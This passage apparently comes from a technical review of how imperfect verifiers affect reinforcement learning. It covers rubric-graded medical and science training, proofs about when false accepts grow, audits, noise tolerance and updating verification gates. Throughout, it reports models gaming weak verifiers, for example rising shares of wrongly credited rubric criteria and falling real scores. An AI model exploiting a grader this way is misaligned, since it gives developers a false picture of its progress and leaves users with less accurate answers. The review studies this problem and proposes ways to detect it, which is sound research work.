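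The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. In all ten runs with a second implementation, the sufficiency verifier left the model worse than exact rewards did, but the gap was 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Five attempts to explain why the gap was smaller failed. When the researchers gave Phi-3.5-mini more preliminary training, which raised its starting score from 0.672 to 0.764, the damage rose from 0.017 to 0.087. This may matter for stronger models, since some skill at the task may be necessary for finding the flaw, but no model in the study had more than 4 billion parameters.

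### A weaker grader and a stronger one

Language models often act as verifiers when no exact check exists. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, or list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the verifier marked as met. They compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies, none of them used in training, independently graded the same answers.

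Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of newly credited criteria for which all three independent judges rejected the credit. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science ones. With the stronger verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science ones. The stronger verifier therefore reduced the exploitation and stopped it from growing, but did not end it.

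A separate medical benchmark, HealthBench, showed the same difference. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The weak verifier's own score was highest at or very near the end of training, so it gave no reason to stop at step 200. The model trained with the stronger verifier kept improving and finished at 0.316.

Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, assumed that an answer had made a claim when it hadn't, or accepted related content in place of what the criterion required. The weak verifier made these mistakes about seven times as often. The proportions hardly changed during training, so an early sample would have shown which mistakes to expect, though not how common they would become.

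A better verifier could not fix omissions in the rubric. Even with the stronger verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A gate for image edits has the same limitation. For example, if none of its checks covers the direction of shadows, it can still let badly lit edits into training even when its other checks are perfectly accurate.

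Models in training have also exploited the verifier for Gaia2, a benchmark for AI agents.

### When acceptance rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when training with automatic checks produces such a reversal. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They assume that the verifier never changes and accepts every correct output, so its only errors are false accepts. If p is the share of outputs it accepts and q is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, the share of correct outputs is p(1 − q). This falls at any moment when

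p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted outputs shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained as more outputs pass. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the share of accepted outputs that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%. The share of outputs that are correct then falls from 45% to 42%, although the reward has gone up. This satisfies Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking.

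Moya and colleagues also derive the condition under which q grows:

(h − g) · (g − r) + q‖h − g‖² > 0

Here g, h and r are the average directions of weight change that make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected outputs, respectively, more likely. The second term is never negative and grows with q if the directions stay the same, so false accepts can reinforce themselves. The first term is positive when the changes that turn rejected outputs into correct ones raise the likelihood of wrongly accepted outputs more than that of correct ones. In the red shirt example, learning to whiten the background helps an editor produce correct cut-outs, but it may raise the likelihood of incomplete shirts on white even more. The first term can also be negative, and if it outweighs the second, false accepts become a smaller share of the outputs that pass.

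A developer cannot in general detect wrongly accepted outputs from the training record, which contains the tasks, the outputs, the verifier's decisions and the model's weights. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing a case in which every accepted output is correct with one in which some are wrong. The verifier makes the same decisions in both, so the model receives the same updates and the records have the same distribution. An alarm based only on the record would therefore go off equally often in both cases. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer wrong outputs without risking correct ones.

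The proof rules out guarantees, but some warning signs may still work in practice. Mahmoud and colleagues had their model answer questions with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely those answers were without the rubric. Within each of four runs, this difference had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the independent judges' scores, and it reached its best value within 100 steps of their peak. The method depends on how well the model interprets the rubric, which was good enough in these runs but might not be in others.

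Audits, which are independent checks of accepted outputs, provide the missing information. Moya and colleagues used audits of some of a language model's responses to correct its training. This reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

A small audit may be enough to show whether a gate has a serious problem. If one accepted picture in five is invalid, a random sample of 14 accepted pictures has a 96% chance of including at least one invalid picture. If one in 20 is invalid, a sample of 59 gives a 95% chance. This takes much less work than testing the gate on 1,000 invalid outputs, and it covers the pictures that the editor will learn from, but the auditor has to recognise the faults. A person can usually spot a missing sleeve but may miss a subtle change to a face.

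### Random errors and repeatable ones

Other theoretical work is more reassuring about imperfect verifiers. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled GRPO with a verifier that makes random mistakes. The outcome depends on

J = (share of correct outputs accepted) − (share of wrong outputs accepted)

If w is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, it changes at the rate

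−η(J / σ)w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The wrong share falls towards zero if J is positive, stays where it is if J is zero, and grows if J is negative. The threshold is the same as in the odds formula for filtered fine-tuning, where the two acceptance rates are equal. Above it, errors slow training down without changing where it ends. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5 as with a perfect verifier. In their experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python improved when J was positive and got worse when it was negative.

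A gate that accepts 50.5% of valid outputs and 2.8% of invalid ones has a J of about 0.48, well above the threshold, even though a third of its targets could be invalid. An editor that starts with 10% valid outputs would still improve greatly by imitating targets that are 67% valid, and 97% of the next round's targets would then be valid.

This recovery requires every kind of invalid output to have the same small chance of passing. In the missing-collar example, the average J at the start is 0.504, but for pictures with that flaw it is 0.505 − 1 = −0.495. An average over all failures can therefore look safe while one kind of failure is spreading. Rad and colleagues give all wrong outputs the same chance of acceptance and acknowledge that the error rates may drift during training.

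*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* provides some of the main experimental evidence that training can tolerate errors. Arunkumar and colleagues cite it for a tolerance of up to 15% random noise, but its current version does not claim a general threshold. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on short programming problems scored within 1 percentage point of the error-free result at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. At 40%, its performance fell substantially. The test had only 90 problems, and the 95% confidence interval at 20% noise runs from 2.9 points worse than the error-free result to 1.8 points better.

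The type of noise explains much of this tolerance. With probability p, the experimenters reversed the test results for every attempt in a group. This reverses the sign of every advantage, so the average update is

(1 − 2p) × the error-free update

At 20% noise, the average update still points in the right direction, with 60% of its noise-free strength. The errors were also redrawn each time a problem came up, so no particular kind of wrong program could reliably benefit.

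When the experimenters replaced the software tests with a language model that predicted their results, the errors were no longer random. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the trained model's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, the model's score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the score the verifier gave it rose. One would expect this pattern if the model had learned to exploit the weaker verifier, but these were single runs and do not prove that it had.

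Repeatable errors do not always spread, however. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined naturally incomplete software tests, which accept some faulty programs. False accepts declined in one of the three model families and stayed flat in the other two, even when training ran for twice as long. But close to half of the reward for wrongly accepted programs went to programs with real bugs, and these bugs were concentrated in tasks that a check of the test suite could have identified beforehand.

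All these experiments used a fixed set of tasks, so errors did less damage than they would in self-play. In the loop that Pu and colleagues studied, where admitting 40% of broken tasks led to collapse, the model also learned which tasks to write, so a mistake by the gate could affect the supply of future tasks. Admitted tasks also stayed in the pool for further practice, so a broken task could affect many updates, while a random error in the programming experiment affected only one.

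An image gate is likely to repeat its errors, because a frozen encoder gives the same picture the same embedding every time. The errors in the programming experiment were random, so the 20% or 30% noise that a language model tolerated there is not a safe allowance for an image gate.

### Freezing or updating the gate

A frozen gate, like the one Thawkar and colleagues used, lets developers compare acceptance rates between rounds, but the model can exploit any flaw in it throughout training. If the mathematics verifier that accepted a lone opening brace were frozen, it would keep accepting it.

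Updating the gate can remove flaws but may also introduce new ones. *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a cautious way of updating a verifier. The system drafts an answer, uses the verifier to find a weakness, and revises the draft once. It also saves useful procedures for later tasks. This is not self-training, because the language model's weights never change, but it faces a similar problem because a bad judgement can affect later answers.

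To test verifiers, Xu and colleagues made copies of answers with one deliberate fault each, such as missing content or an unsupported claim. They then chose the verifier with the highest accuracy on its worst kind of fault. Suppose one verifier prefers the original over the faulty copy 95% of the time for three kinds of fault but only 50% for a fourth, while another scores 80% on all four. The first has the higher average, 84%, but does no better than chance on the fourth kind, so this method would choose the second.

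A new verifier replaced the old one only if it improved on the kind of fault the old one judged least accurately, beat the old one on a separate set of pairs, and did not get much worse on any kind of fault. In one update for story-writing tasks, accuracy on the weakest kind rose from 37.5% to 100%. Like zero false accepts on a finite probe, a perfect score on a finite set of pairs doesn't rule out errors on other pairs, but the new verifier was also better at choosing between answers in a separate set.

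Updating the verifier helped only slightly overall. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, an independent model preferred the system's answers to ordinary ones 58.3% of the time with updates and 56.6% with a frozen verifier. Removing the revision step lowered the figure to 50.8%, so most of the gain came from revision itself. The comparison is also weak evidence about training, where a model has many more opportunities to learn a verifier's flaws.

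A developer could test an image gate in the same way. They could make altered copies of a clean picture of the red shirt by erasing a sleeve, changing the colour or pasting the player back in, and require the gate to reject each copy. If an audit found a new kind of false accept, the developer could add examples of it to the test and update the gate. The altered pictures provide information that the training record lacks, because the developer knows which version is correct. Updating the gate only to fit the editor's accepted outputs would not add that information.

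### Testing on data that the loop has not used

A gate can also make a model look better than it is without making any false accepts. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a 27-billion-parameter language model wrote programs that changed its own weights. In each of five generations, the model proposed eight changes. The researchers tested every proposal on the same 500 mathematics problems, kept the one with the largest improvement, and started the next generation from the resulting model. The model saw these problems only during testing, and a program compared its answers with known ones.

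Accuracy on the 500 gate problems rose 2.50 percentage points, from 73.95% to 76.45%. On another 500 problems that played no part in selection, it rose 1.45 points, from 76.30% to 77.75%. Four generations produced an accepted change, raising gate accuracy by 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points, and the fifth produced none.

Selection on the gate problems could explain the difference between the two gains. The model's answers vary at random, so some proposals score well by luck, and keeping the best one favours those. If this variation gave the gate score a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the best of 40 changes with no effect would appear to gain about 0.9 points on average. Using the same problems each time also favours changes that help only on those problems.

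The evidence for this explanation is weak, though. Under the same assumption, random variation in the answers alone would give the difference between the two gains a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so a difference of 1.05 points could easily be due to chance. Either way, the gain of 1.45 points is the better estimate of what the model learned. The second set of problems remains a fair test only as long as nobody uses its results to choose between models.

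Held-out tasks correct for selection, but they do not reveal a flaw in the verifier if the same verifier scores them. The sufficiency verifier's score was 0.940 on held-out examples, even though the true reward on those examples had fallen to 0.667. Similarly, an editor that had learned to fool its gate would probably get excellent scores from that gate on new photographs too. To detect the problem, developers need both new photographs and a judge that does not share the gate's flaws.
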